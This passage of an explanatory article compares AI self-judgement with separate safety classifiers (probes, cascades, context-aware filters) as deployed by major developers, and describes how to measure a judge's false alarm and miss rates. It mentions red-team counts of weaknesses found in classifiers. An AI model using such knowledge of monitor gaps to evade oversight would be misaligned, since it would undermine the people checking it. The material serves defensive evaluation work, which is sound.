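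*Self-Guard* (2026) describes a different method with a similar name. That method begins with reminders to be responsible and doesn't label the finished reply.

### What developers deploy

The large developers have described the filters they use against their most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. None of these filters relies on asking the model that wrote a reply whether the reply was harmful.

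Anthropic's earlier system used separate language models as classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the reply. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23% more computation, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its practical use. Llama 2's 9% false alarm rate is more than twenty times that refusal rate.

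In the new system, a probe monitors every exchange while the model is writing. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether it is flagged. Anthropic ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic for a month. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic on to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. That is 50 flags per 100,000 exchanges, compared with 9,089 for Llama 2 in the example at the start of this section. The two filters look for very different things, but the comparison gives an idea of how few flags a developer will tolerate when each one means a refusal.

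This arrangement, called a cascade, can tolerate a high false alarm rate at the first stage. Suppose a second judge reads only the 9,089 replies that Llama 2 flagged, and that it catches 98% of toxic replies with a 1% false alarm rate. It would confirm about 96 toxic replies and wrongly flag about 90 others, so about half of the final flags would be right. In practice the second judge would do worse, because the acceptable replies it reads are ones the first stage already mistook for toxic. It also can't catch toxic replies that the first stage missed.

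Anthropic's classifiers now read the reply together with the conversation, because some replies look harmless without the request that produced them. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older design, and 2 in 226,000 against one that read the whole exchange. The second rate is about half the first, but with only two weaknesses found, the difference could be chance. Toxicity can also depend on context, since "They all do that" may be harmless or hateful depending on the question. A separate classifier can use that context even though it didn't write the reply.

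Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues say the main reason was cost, since checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the expense. When choosing thresholds, they weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are very rare. They also tested a cascade in which the probe classified the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the uncertain ones. The cascade had a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlapped. The model in this cascade does classify prompts addressed to itself, but only about 8% of them.

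OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier flags content on sensitive topics such as biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines only the flagged content.

Separate filters also let a company change what a model will do without retraining it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

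Users noticed the false alarms. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a commentary on the launch, describes the filters as apparently "quite sensitive", and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the company says it is working to reduce such errors. A less restricted model, Claude Opus 4.8, could still answer a flagged request. Anthropic's early data, which Interconnects quotes, showed that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That rate would probably be unacceptable if every flagged user got no answer.

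Missing one insult in a toxicity filter does far less damage than missing one pathogen recipe in a weapons filter, and fewer people will spend days trying to extract an insult. A developer might therefore accept a simpler toxicity filter that misses more. The objections to self-judgement based on cost and false alarms apply just as much to toxicity, and perhaps more, because people disagree about so many cases.

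### Testing a self-judge before relying on it

A useful test starts with the system's own replies, from conversations like those it will have in use. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, reports that replaying conversations from a deployed system measures misbehaviour more accurately. The judge should see each reply exactly as it will in the finished product. If the product will ask for a judgement through a follow-up question in the original conversation, testing in a fresh context may overstate how well the judge will perform.

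The false alarm rate is easier to measure than the miss rate. In a random sample of several thousand replies, almost all will be acceptable, and the different kinds will appear about as often as they do in normal use. People only need to read the replies that the judge flags to count its false alarms.

Misses are much harder to find. In the example, Llama 2 passed 90,911 replies, of which two were toxic, and nobody can read that many to find two. A separate judge helps here. Suppose people check everything that either judge flagged and confirm 80 toxic replies found by the self-judge and 70 found by the separate one, with 60 found by both. The self-judge caught 60 of the 70 that the other judge found, so its miss rate is about 14%. If the two judges' misses are unrelated, the total number of toxic replies is about

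80 × 70 / 60 ≈ 93

The two judges together found 90 toxic outputs, which suggests that both missed about three more. If they tend to miss the same kinds of output, the number missed by both is higher, and so is the self-judge's miss rate. The separate judge should therefore be as different as possible from the writing model, and people should also read a random sample of the outputs that both judges passed.

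Subtle toxicity needs a separate test, because a random sample will contain very little of it. Asking the model for sarcastic or euphemistic abuse, as Wen and colleagues did, can produce more examples, but the test should also include demeaning replies that the model wrote without being asked to. If a judge misses 20 of 200 subtly toxic replies, its true miss rate is probably between 7% and 15%, which is precise enough for most decisions. If it misses 2 of 20, the rate could be from about 3% to 30%.

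People have to supply the reference labels, and they need a written definition before they start. Shen and colleagues had two people label each text and a third settle disagreements. The labellers' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for GPT-3.5's texts but 0.61 for those of OPT, an older Meta model whose writing is often incoherent. GPT-5-mini also disagreed with the human labels most often on OPT's texts. When people disagree about a text, a judge that differs from the majority isn't necessarily wrong.

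Comparing a model's own judgement with a separate judge's is fair only if both have the same false alarm rate, since a stricter judge will always catch more. Cunningham and colleagues set each of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and compared how many attacks got through. If a judge only answers yes or no, the probability it gives to "yes" can serve as a score with an adjustable threshold, as in self-diagnosis. The threshold should be chosen on one set of replies and the error rates measured on another.

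The results should include margins of error. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, in which only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Developers also need to repeat the test whenever they update the model, because a new version may write different toxic replies and judge them by a different standard.
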